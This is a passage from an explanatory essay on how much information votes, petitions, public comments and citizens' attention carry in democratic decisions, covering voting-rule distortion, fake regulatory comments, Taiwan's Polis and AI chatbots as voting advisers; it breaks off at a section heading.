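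Rules that use chance can need even less information. Electing the favourite of one randomly chosen voter requires only one name from the whole electorate and gives an expected distortion below 3. According to Chen and colleagues, the best expected distortion that a rule using chance can achieve with everyone's full ranking is between about 2.11 and 2.14. But an unlucky draw can produce a very bad result. In *Concentration of Distortion*, Fain, Fan and Munagala (2020) let several randomly chosen voters each nominate a favourite and then have everyone vote among the nominees. With ten nominators in a large electorate, the probability that the distortion exceeds 22 is below one in a thousand. Kempe remarks that even university departments whose members understand probability almost never decide by lot.

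### Asking about strength, or predicting it

Much of the recent work keeps the ranking and adds a few questions about how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) lets the voting rule ask each voter for the exact value she places on a few candidates, choosing later questions based on earlier answers. With λ questions per voter and m candidates, the rule achieves a distortion on the order of m to the power 1/λ when voters outnumber candidates. For 1,000 candidates, that is roughly 1,000 with one question, 32 with two and 10 with three. Even a few such questions can require many bits, since an exact number could take infinitely many.

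Software might instead predict how strongly people feel. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) examines how useful such predictions are when they may be wrong. Suppose there are 20 candidates, and every voter ranks Jones second while the other 19 split the first places equally. The software predicts that each voter likes her top two equally, which would make Jones worth 19 times as much to voters overall as any other candidate. But if voters care only about their favourites, Jones is worth nothing to them. A voting rule that puts any limit on the loss from a wrong prediction must therefore pass over Jones, even when the prediction is right.

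Ignoring constant factors, a rule that doesn't use randomness can have a distortion of m when the prediction is right and m³ when it is wrong, m² in both cases, or something in between. A prediction that names only the best candidate doesn't help at all. Tossing a coin to choose between following the prediction and using the best ranking rule avoids most of this difficulty, because on average it achieves at least half of what either would have achieved alone.

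These results apply to a prediction from any source, including a language model. Jarrett, Pîslar and Bakker (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned language models to stand in for particular people in a consensus-finding exercise and found this feasible. They judge a stand-in by whether it leads to the same outcome as the person would, but this criterion doesn't limit the harm when the outcomes differ. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies "digital twins" that represent citizens' political preferences. It points out that a personal twin can be checked against what its owner says, while a twin for a whole group has to combine views without losing the differences between them.

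### How far the guarantees apply to real elections

Worst cases may be very rare, and the ranking of ballot types can change once they are set aside. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that voters make random mistakes, and make more of them when they value two candidates almost equally. At one plausible noise level, a voter who values two candidates at 1 and 0 ranks them wrongly 0.7% of the time, while a voter who values them at 0.6 and 0.5 does so 38% of the time. The size of a majority then shows how strongly people feel, even though no single ballot does.

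Under this model, Borda and Copeland, which use full rankings, have a distortion of at most about 5.1 at that noise level, however many candidates stand. Plurality's distortion can be close to 9 with 20 candidates and close to 49 with 100. Plurality did better in the worst-case analysis, where its distortion was at most m² and that of the other two rules had no limit. So the extra bits in a ranking improve decisions if voters err in the way this model assumes, though the result requires a very large electorate in which voters make mistakes independently.

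Some loss remains even in average-case analysis. Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen (2026) call some worst-case results overly pessimistic. But they prove that when people rank items to be divided among them, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 1.58, even if people's values for the items are drawn at random from a known distribution.

Insincere answers are a more serious problem when ballots ask how strongly voters feel. In the clinic vote, A's 40 lukewarm supporters would get a better result by claiming to feel strongly. If everyone makes that claim, the extra bit carries no information and A wins again. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, in several settings, the best rules among those that give voters no reason to lie use only rankings. This suggests that much of the gain from asking about strength depends on honest answers.

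Voters may also not know the values that a detailed ballot asks for. Kempe thinks software agents in an economic setting could calculate their values well enough, but finds it much less realistic that people could measure their distance from a politician. Even a short ballot can take effort, because a voter may have to rank all the candidates in her head before filling it in. Giving each voter the same 100 points also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that without some assumption of this kind, no deterministic rule that uses rankings has any limit on its distortion.

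All of these ratios compare the winner with the best candidate on the ballot. If the council shortlisted three bad sites for the clinic, a rule with a distortion of 1 would pick the least bad of them.

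## What do petitions and consultations add between elections?

Petitions and consultations let people raise questions that aren't on the ballot, at any time, and explain their reasons. For example, a resident who dislikes all three sites a council has proposed for a clinic can start a petition for a fourth. The effect of petitions and consultations usually depends on someone reading them and choosing to act.

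### What a signature adds

British citizens and UK residents can start or sign petitions on Parliament's website. According to UK Parliament's *Find, sign and create petitions*, the government responds to petitions that get 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those with more than 100,000 for debate.

The form doesn't let people register opposition, so a signature's information lies in who signed and which petition they chose. With 1,000 equally popular petitions, the choice would carry about 10 bits. These eight examples, from the website and a committee list published by UK Parliament, show that real petitions differ enormously in popularity.

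| Petition | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Against digital ID | 2,984,191 |
| Against banning social media for under-16s | 217,682 |
| Make drivers report collisions with cats | 189,192 |
| Hold a referendum on proportional representation | 42,329 |
| Stop supermarkets throwing away edible food | 18,558 |
| Weekend access to death certification for burials | 16,506 |
| Fund full STI screening in early pregnancy | 1,149 |
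| Donate migrant boats to Ukraine | 436 |

Learning which of the eight somebody had signed gives only about 0.83 bits, because 86% of the signatures are on one petition.

The government mostly needs a petition's signature total. A count between zero and the UK's roughly 69 million residents takes at most about 26 bits, and the two thresholds sort that count into three classes, which carry at most 1.6 bits. The last 2.88 million signatures on the digital ID petition therefore triggered nothing further under the rules, though ministers almost certainly noticed them. People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the petition, not cared or never heard of it.

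Petitions have much lower latency than elections. The digital ID petition opened on 9 July 2025, reached 10,000 signatures 56 days later and passed 100,000 after another 19 days (UK Parliament, 2025). On 2 October, 29 days after the petition reached 10,000 signatures, the government replied that it would introduce digital ID within the current Parliament. MPs debated the petition on 8 December.

Few petitions receive a government response. UK Parliament's *Petitions* page listed 122 responses in July 2025 and 282 by April 2026. That is about 19 a month for the whole country.

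### The bits in a written comment

US federal agencies must publish most proposed regulations, invite written comments from anyone and respond to the significant comments. A 200-word comment of about 1,200 characters carries about 2,900 bits by Shannon's early estimate of the redundancy in English. His later experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a text, suggested roughly one bit per character, or about 1,200 bits for the same comment.

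*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts an average of 1.52 million published comments a year on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, from 2016 to 2025, compared with about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007. If every recent comment were an original text of 200 words, a year's comments would hold about 1.8 billion bits, ten times the entropy of all the votes in the 2024 presidential election.

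Most of those bits encode wording, so a second estimate counts only the position a commenter takes. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to extract the claims in them. The proposed rules average about 18 provisions each. Identifying one provision takes about 4.1 bits, and asking the agency to keep, change or drop it takes another 1.6, so a position takes about six bits in total.

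The reasons given in a comment can matter more than the position it takes. A farmer who points out that a reporting deadline falls in lambing season gives the agency a reason to move it, unlike a thousand people who say only that they dislike it. Spangher and colleagues classify 30% of all comments, and nearly one in ten comments from individuals, as technical. Claims also differ by group, with industry's mostly about costs (63%), law firms' mostly about legal authority (67%), and labour unions raising safety more than any other issue.

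### How much of it reaches the rule?

Marcum and Paine, who used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, note that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. They describe the few useful, substantive comments in the largest dockets (the files for each regulation) as a relatively weak signal.

Spangher and colleagues could link about 18% of comments to an agency response. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Some comments also seem to have supplied the final wording. Agencies directly adopted language from 10.8% of the comments matched to provisions they changed and 26% of those matched to provisions they added. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of these labels. The adoption rates exclude provisions that agencies kept unchanged or dropped, so the chance for a typical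 comment is lower. An agency may also have planned the change before the comment arrived.

A narrower study suggests that the number of comments makes little difference. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched comments to individual obligations, such as deadlines and emission limits, in rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more people had commented on and 51.5% of the rest. Even if half of all obligations had that many commenters, knowing which ones did would give only about 0.02 bits of information about whether the agency revised each one. Within a single rulemaking, the difference was indistinguishable from chance. Obligations that drew opposition changed about as often as those that drew support, and most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on.

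This is roughly what one would expect if the EPA weighs arguments rather than counting comments, since one good comment can be enough to change a rule. One would also expect it if the EPA mostly ignores comments. Fan and Yao cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no corresponding change to the text. That figure doesn't show which explanation is right either, because an agency can cite a comment in order to reject it.

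### Copies, fakes and inflated counts

When ten thousand people send the same 200-word form letter, someone who has read one copy learns only who else sent it from the rest. The number of copies takes about 13 bits to record, whereas counting the text of every copy separately would give 12 million. The EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that the agency received 121,798 submissions on a recent water rule and posted 2,095, including 47 records that each represented a mass campaign.

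Fake comments are harder to deal with, because the count no longer shows how many people commented. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). The broadband industry had funded a campaign that submitted millions of fake comments in favour of repeal and sent about half a million fake letters to Congress. One college student who opposed repeal submitted about 7.7 million comments under invented names.

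That left about four million genuine comments, outnumbered more than four to one by fakes, so readers could learn very little from the totals about what real commenters wanted. The fakes did less harm to the arguments, since another copy of a familiar letter gives the agency nothing new to answer. The FCC, which went ahead with the repeal, cited some comments by number, and an earlier study by Handan-Nader used those citations to recover about 1,200 links between comments and responses. Spangher and colleagues found roughly nine times as many additional links where the agency had answered without a citation. The combined total is still tiny compared with 22 million comments, although one response can answer many identical letters.

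Until September 2026, a commenter could inflate the count on Regulations.gov without using fake names. The form asked anyone attaching a file how many people the file represented, accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this, one docket's total went from 310 to over a million by the next day. A technical order about a single aircraft model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported almost half a million responses to a proposal for which the site had posted 164,654. A six-digit number takes 20 bits to specify, and entering one could add hundreds of thousands to the total.

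Elected officials have more reason than agency staff to care about volume. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees, all sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

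The board rejected the fees by seven votes to five, and insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because almost 40 local governments had also objected, a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake.

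### Machine-written comments and machine summaries

Language models can word every letter in a campaign differently, which defeats software that groups near-identical texts. The arguments vary much less than the wording. *Argument Collapse (2026)* compared essays by people and by models on 195 debates from the *New York Times*. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of those by models given no special instructions. A few of the model essays therefore cover most of the arguments in the rest.

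An agency also cannot replace a consultation by asking a language model what the public would say. Spangher and colleagues tested models on 558 dockets and found that real commenters had made only 18–30% of the claims the models produced. Of GPT-5 mini's claims, 5.1% opposed the proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of people's claims, and under 1% drew on personal experience, compared with 5.8%. Telling models to write as a union or a company changed the side they took more than the arguments they made. The test covered GPT-5 and older models. Newer ones may do better, but they would still have to guess at facts that only the people affected know.

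Summarising what people did write is a more promising use of AI. At least seven federal agencies already use AI tools to help analyse comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)* tested how well 18 language models summarised opinions from 300 people on each of ten questions. The summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

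The summaries also represented minority views less well. In a larger test with 1,000 opinions on tariffs, scores for how well the summary captured a person's opinion were up to 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them. The gap was about 0.02 on an open-ended question about AI, and at most 0.002 between randomly chosen groups. The scores came from a small model trained on human ratings, which it matched only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48), so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The summaries also captured opinions with unusual reasoning less well, and most of these came from people who did not consider themselves a minority. This loss matters because an unexpected argument carries more information than another version of a common one.

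*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries (2025)* describes how models use some parts of a long text less than others, often neglecting the middle, so a summary could leave out people who spoke in that part. The test of 18 models found no meaningful effect of order, perhaps because its inputs were short opinions. Two models can also both look accurate but disagree about what a set of comments is about. *When Models Disagree (2026)* proposes comparing several models and using their disagreements to audit how faithfully a summary preserves the arguments.

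### Petitions, Polis and budgets in Taiwan

Taiwan's platforms reduce how much free text officials have to interpret. In Klein and Tang, *Conversation with Ezra Klein*, Tang explains that the administration must respond to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures, and that people under 18 can sign. If a petition concerns several agencies, they will probably meet with the people involved. The threshold is about one resident in 4,600, slightly harder to reach than the UK's one in 6,900, but a meeting lets officials ask petitioners what they meant.

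For some contested questions, Taiwan has used Polis, an online tool that collects votes on short statements. A participant sees one statement at a time, written by the organisers or another participant, and marks "agree", "disagree" or "pass". She can add a statement of her own but can't reply to anyone else's, which makes trolling harder. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and places people who vote alike close together. It then divides the participants into groups and searches for statements that every group supports. One way to score a statement is to take the share of each group that agrees with it and multiply these shares together, as in this invented example about a ride-hailing app.

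| Statement | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city should ban the app | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 |
| Every car must carry passenger insurance | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

The ban would rank first by a simple headcount, but insurance ranks far ahead by score. If group A brought in another 9,000 people who thought the same way, overall support for the ban would rise to 89%, but its score would stay at 0.09.

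Each response carries at most 1.58 bits, so someone who votes on 50 statements can send up to 79 bits, about as much as 26 ballots with eight candidates each. The actual figure is lower because Polis can find groups only if people's votes are partly predictable. In the example, knowing a person's group cuts the information in their vote on the ban from 0.68 bits to 0.47.

Tang's main example is the dispute over Uber. People who disagreed about whether the company exploited its drivers agreed on insurance, vehicle registration and surge pricing that didn't undercut wages. Taiwan legalised app-based taxis in 2016 on broadly similar terms. This is a good example for Polis, but it is only one, described by an advocate, and officials might have reached similar rules without Polis.

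Tang also argued that fake accounts stand out when people vote on hundreds of statements, because scripted accounts answer too much alike. That defence is weaker now that a language model can give each account its own opinions. Enough fakes could form a separate group and lower the score of any statement they rejected. Identity checks are therefore important, and Tang points out that buying a SIM card in Taiwan requires two photo IDs, which makes it hard to register thousands of accounts by phone.

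Participatory budgeting is another of the Taiwanese channels that Tang recommends. Typically, residents propose projects, officials check their cost and feasibility, and residents vote on how to spend a fixed sum. Choosing three projects from a list of 20 carries up to 10.2 bits. If the city commits in advance to funding the winners, the votes decide how it spends the money without anyone having to interpret them. However, the sum is usually a small part of the city's budget, and a conscientious voter has to read 20 project descriptions.

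## How much attention can citizens give to public decisions?

Choosing three projects from a list of 20 takes up to 10.2 bits, which a person can send in about a second. Reading 20 descriptions of 200 words each takes about ten minutes. Most of the work of voting is finding out what to mark on the ballot. How much of that work citizens do depends on how fast they take in information, how much time they spend on politics and what they stand to gain.

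### About ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second, and each word counts as five characters. At Shannon's later estimate of about one bit per character of English, the typist's rate is

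$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Their rate is therefore lower than 47 bits per second, a figure that assumes all 26 letters are equally likely and each carries 4.7 bits. Meister explains in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that at ten bits a second, a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings in the next second.

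Other activities give figures of a similar size.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for whichever lamp lights up | Two to ten lamps, divided by reaction time | about 5 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | About 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Following a talk in English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
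| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | About 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Seven to nine letters per glance | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | Usually two objects in half a second | 30–50 |

Neither slow hands nor limited senses explain these rates. If slow hands were the limit, blindfolded cube solvers would spend much longer turning the cube than inspecting it, but they spend about as long on each. Zheng and Meister calculate that one colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has six million of these cells, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times the rate at which the person acts.

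The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of about five to 20, and some of the entries for reading and recognition are higher. Several of these figures, however, come from champions. The volunteers in the typing study averaged 51 words a minute (Zimmer, 2024), or about 4 bits per second.

### What the estimate leaves out

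Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, estimates the rate for body movement at about 465 bits per second when sampled ten times a second.

Such figures depend on what counts as an action. Measuring a toe scratch in microns instead of centimetres gives more possible movements and therefore more bits, with no natural place to stop. Zheng and Meister avoid this by fixing a task first. For a typist, pressing a different key changes the result, but holding the same key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that turning a Rubik's cube takes elaborate coordination of muscles, touch and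 sight, but the measure counts only the choice of turn. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, and reading a manifesto is one, so that figure is the relevant one here.

Another objection is that people see far more than they can report. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of a uniformly detailed scene an illusion, because colour and sharpness fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. They suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table. *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions* shows that people take in more than some theories allow. After a brief look at a set of coloured objects, participants could report how common any colour was, not just the average colour and the spread. That is still little information, since reporting nine colour groups at ten levels of frequency each would take at most 30 bits.

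People might also learn unconsciously at a much higher rate. Kittens raised among vertical stripes developed differently wired visual brains, but Zheng and Meister calculate that the change reflected only about two bits of information, because the stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40. Meister told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that faster unconscious learning is possible in principle but he knows of no example. Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings that never reaches their behaviour.

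### Why a voter may choose to stay ignorant

People could learn a good deal about politics even at 10 bits a second, but Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most have no selfish reason to. Studying the candidates takes time, and the knowledge improves a voter's own life only if her vote decides the election. Economists call choosing to stay uninformed for this reason rational ignorance.

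In a US presidential election, the chance of casting the deciding vote is the chance that the voter's state is tied, multiplied by the chance that the national result then depends on that state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated this in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009), using polls from a week before the 2008 election. The chance averaged 1 in 60 million and was about 1 in 10 million in the four most favourable states. For 2016, Gelman (2016) put it at 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania and told voters in Wyoming and Oklahoma that they had no realistic chance of making a difference in the electoral college.

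Suppose the better president would be worth $1,000 to a voter, and ten hours of study would raise her chance of identifying that candidate from 60% to 90%. If she is an average voter, the study is worth

$$\frac{1}{60{,}000{,}000} \times 0.3 \times \$1{,}000 = \$0.000005$$

If a voter spends 10 hours studying the presidential candidates and values her time at $20 an hour, the study costs her $200. If it has a 1 in 200 million chance of changing who wins, the better president would have to be worth $40 billion to her personally for the expected benefit to cover that cost.

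The answer changes if she cares about other people. The Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* notes that a deciding vote affects 300 million people and uses a hypothetical benefit of $100 to each of them.

| | Average voter | Voter in one of the four states |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deciding the election | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Value of ten hours' study, counting only herself | $0.000005 | $0.00003 |
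| Value of ten hours' study, counting everyone | $150 | $900 |

If a voter counts the benefits to everyone, studying the candidates is easily worthwhile in the four states but not quite worthwhile on average. Downs's conclusion therefore depends on voters being selfish, as well as on the small chance that one vote decides the election. The altruistic calculation also assumes that she values a stranger's dollar as much as her own and correctly judges which candidate would benefit the country. A voter in Wyoming has little reason to study the candidates whether she is selfish or altruistic, unless she enjoys politics or thinks she has a duty to follow it.

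### A year of political attention in bits

The average American spends over 7.5 hours a day on media, and 14.2% of that goes to news, according to the news site Inverse, reporting on a 2020 study by Allen and colleagues. That is about 64 minutes a day. At 10 bits per second, this amounts to about 14 million bits a year, enough to encode roughly 2.3 million words of English. *How much time do people spend with news across media?* (Nielsen, 2017) gives a similar estimate of 70 minutes a day in 2010, including 32 minutes watching television.

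An hour a day is an average. *Putting Fake News In Context* (Watts, 2021) reports from the same 2020 study that three quarters of Americans spend under a minute a day on online news.

Aridor, Dekel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital News Consumption*, measured exposure to election content more directly during the 2024 US campaign. Software installed with permission on the phones of several thousand Android users checked the screen every three seconds for more than 500 election-related words and names. The median person saw such terms for about 21 seconds a day, out of 5.5 hours of phone use.

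| What people saw | Time per day | Bits per year at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| News in all media, US average, 2010 | 70 minutes | 15 million |
| News in all media, US average, 2020 study | 64 minutes | 14 million |
| Online news, three quarters of Americans | under 1 minute | under 220,000 |
| Election content on a phone, median user, autumn 2024 | 21 seconds | 77,000 |

Over the 65 days before the election, 21 seconds a day adds up to 23 minutes, or about 14,000 bits, which is enough for a 2,300-word article. The median user saw the names of members of Congress for 0.4 seconds a day, although a sitting member was running in about 89% of districts. The phone data exclude iPhones and television, where Americans get most of their news. But the 21 seconds may be too high for phones, because words like "debate" or "swing" can appear in text unrelated to an election.

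The figure of 14 million bits for all media is an upper bound that greatly overstates what a citizen learns from the news about public decisions. The 10-bit rate applies to people concentrating hard on a task, and few people watch the evening news that way. Much of the news is about sport, crime and weather. Gaebler, Westwood and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly a million segments from the three big US broadcast networks in *No news is good news?* and found that the time devoted to political issues had fallen substantially over 50 years. Repetition reduces the total further, since the fifth report of a speech adds almost nothing to the first. People also forget most of what they hear.

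Time spent on news may also be shrinking. In Pew Research Center surveys, fewer Americans now say they follow the news regularly than in 2016. In *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, news made up 0.8% of website visits in the US and 2.7% in Spain. These figures exclude what people learn about government from their rent, their children's school or a wait in an emergency room, and for some decisions that may be the best information they have.

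### When every bit has a price

Downs explains why a voter might learn little, but not which things she will learn. The economist Christopher Sims offered a way to answer that in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). Newspapers and statistics are nearly free, he reasoned, so the scarce resource is the attention needed to absorb them, and mutual information can measure it. In a common version of his model, each bit costs an amount λ. A person chooses what to notice so as to maximise

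$$E[\text{benefit}] - \lambda\, I(X;Y)$$

where X is the state of the world and Y is what she notices about it. Suppose she thinks two candidates equally likely to be the better one, and expects to gain v by voting for the right one. Here v is the value of the right result multiplied by the chance that her vote decides it. Her best choice is to pay just enough attention that her probability q of voting for the better candidate satisfies

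$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 2^{v/\lambda}$$

| Expected gain, as a multiple of the price of a bit | Chance of voting for the better candidate | Bits she absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.000009 |

In the earlier example, ten hours of study raised the voter's accuracy from 60% to 90%, a gain of about half a bit for $200. A useful bit therefore costs her about $400. If she starts with no idea which candidate is better and counts only her own $1,000 benefit, her accuracy stays at 50%. An average voter who counts everyone's benefit reaches 70%, and a voter who does the same in one of the four most favourable states reaches over 99%.

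Filip Matějka and Guido Tabellini applied the model to election campaigns in 2021. It predicts that voters pay most attention to issues where they have the most at stake and are least sure what will happen. A farmer follows farm subsidies closely, while the taxpayers who each contribute a few dollars ignore them. Politicians therefore have reason to please farmers and neglect services that give everyone a small benefit.

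Aridor and colleagues' phone data partly fit the model. The median user's exposure to election content barely changed during the campaign, except on election day and on the day Harris debated Trump, when a lot of new information was easily available and exposure rose by 44%. But users at the 90th percentile saw more than 50 times as much election content as those at the 10th, and their stakes in the election seem unlikely to have differed that much. The median user also spent 9.6 times as long looking at the names of leading celebrities as at those of leading politicians. Some people evidently follow politics for pleasure. The model can be adjusted to fit this by assuming that attention takes less effort for people who enjoy politics, but it then explains less.

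### Cues and endorsements

A voter may not need to study the issues if she knows whom to trust. Jiang observes that a few words can convey a lot when speaker and listener share a language, history and assumptions. A party's name works this way for many voters. An endorsement of one of two candidates takes one bit, or a tenth of a second at 10 bits per second. If the endorser has a 90% chance of picking the better candidate for her, following the endorsement gives her as good a chance of choosing that candidate as ten hours of study did.

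In a 1994 study of five competing Californian ballot measures on car insurance, Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like those who knew the details.

Cues such as party labels and endorsements work less well for people who cannot judge them. In mock elections, Richard Lau and David Redlawsk (2001) found that using these cues made politically expert participants more likely to choose the candidate who fitted their own preferences, and novices less likely. People can also follow cues instead of thinking about the policy itself. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed students generous and strict welfare plans and told them which party supported each one. The students mostly sided with their party, even when its plan went against their own ideology.

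A shared cue also makes voters' mistakes correlated. If a million people follow an endorser who is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time, just as one follower would be.

### Errors that cancel, and errors that don't

Even without cues, ignorant voters may do little harm if their mistakes cancel out. Suppose 10,000 people vote, 500 of them know which candidate is better, and the other 9,500 toss coins. The better candidate can expect 5,250 votes, and would lose only by falling more than 250 short of that. The standard deviation is about 49 votes, so this is very unlikely. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made the best-known case for this kind of cancellation in *The Rational Public* (1992), arguing that public opinion as a whole is stable and sensible although most individuals know little. But if more than about 52.6% of the 9,500 vote for the worse candidate, that candidate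 wins.

César Martinelli asked in 2006 whether voters' errors still cancel out when voters choose how much to learn. In a larger electorate, each voter learns less because her vote is less likely to decide the result, but there are more voters whose small amounts of knowledge add up. If learning even a little takes some minimum effort, voters in a large electorate learn nothing, and the majority is as likely to be wrong as right. If learning a little takes almost no effort, and the effort rises slowly enough as voters learn more, the majority is almost certain to be right.

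Sims's price per bit falls between these cases because a very small improvement in accuracy costs very little. At $400 a bit, Martinelli's approach gives the following results for any large electorate.

| Value of the right result to each voter | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 72% |
| $4,000 | 90% |
| $40,000 | 99% |

In the first row, the electorate has a million members, and each votes correctly about 50.03% of the time. Together they absorb about a quarter of a bit, at a total cost of about $98. Nobody sets out to learn so little about politics, but people do pick up such small amounts by accident. For the median user in Aridor and colleagues' data, about 60% of encounters with election terms were isolated, such as an advertisement or a recommended video.

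The weak point is the assumption that voters err independently. An advantage of 0.03 percentage points disappears if one misleading story moves everybody half a point the wrong way. Published odds of casting the deciding vote suggest that such shared shifts are large. If the 131 million Americans who voted in 2008 had chosen independently and almost at random, a national popular vote would have had roughly a 1 in 17,000 chance of being decided by a single ballot. Gelman and colleagues estimated the chance at 1 in 60 million. The electoral college explains some of the difference, but much of it arises because opinion swings by whole percentage points, which makes an exact tie far less likely. At 1 in 60 million, voters with $1,000 at stake would learn so little that the better candidate's expected lead would be about two votes nationwide.

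Direct evidence also shows that uninformed voters tend to err in the same direction. Larry Bartels (1996) studied the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 and estimated how each voter would have voted if as well informed as the best-informed people of similar age, income, religion and other traits. Individual votes differed from these estimates by about ten percentage points on average. Most of the differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. For comparison, Trump won the 2024 popular vote by 1.5 points. Well-informed people may differ from others in ways Bartels could not measure, so some of the effect may not be due to knowledge.

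Bryan Caplan found shared errors about policy too. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he compared the public's answers to economic questions with those of professional economists. The public was consistently more pessimistic about trade and labour-saving technology, even after he adjusted for income and ideology. Calling these differences errors assumes that the economists were right.

### AI assistants that inform voters

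Software can make it easier for voters to find out which party fits their views. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which millions of people use before elections, asks users to agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 statements and compares their answers with the parties'. The answers convey about 60 bits in total, which would take six seconds at 10 bits per second. In practice, answering takes several minutes because people have to read the statements and think about them.

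Chatbots are beginning to serve the same purpose. *Polistemics* (2026) cites surveys in which 24% of people used generative AI to look for information each week, double the share a year earlier, and up to 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for political information during the 2024 general election. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) argues that chatbots are more likely than specialised tools to reach voters who know little about politics, and these voters have the most to gain.

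The study tested this use by giving Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 people who answered a survey after the 2025 German election. The model's recommendation matched that of an expert model for just under 70% of them. For just over 10%, it risked steering them towards a party that fitted their views poorly. People also make mistakes when they choose without a model. Lau and Redlawsk estimated in 1997 that about a quarter of voters in US presidential elections chose a candidate who did not fit their own preferences, though a two-candidate race is easier than a choice among seven or more German parties.

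An AI model's errors matter more if they favour one party, and *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* found apparent biases. Suppose 13% of voters followed a model that recommended the wrong party to 30% of them, and half of those mistakes favoured the same party. That party would gain almost two percentage points, minus the votes of anyone who would have chosen it anyway. Human advisers make mistakes too, but voters who each ask a different friend will not all get the same wrong advice.

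Accuracy can also change overnight for everyone who uses the same model. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) repeatedly put election questions to chatbots during the campaign, partly to see how updates changed their answers. It cites earlier surveys in which chatbots often got election questions wrong and misquoted their own sources. Newer models are probably more accurate than those surveyed, but a voter who asks because she doesn't know the answer will still have trouble noticing a mistake.

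### Assistants that act for voters

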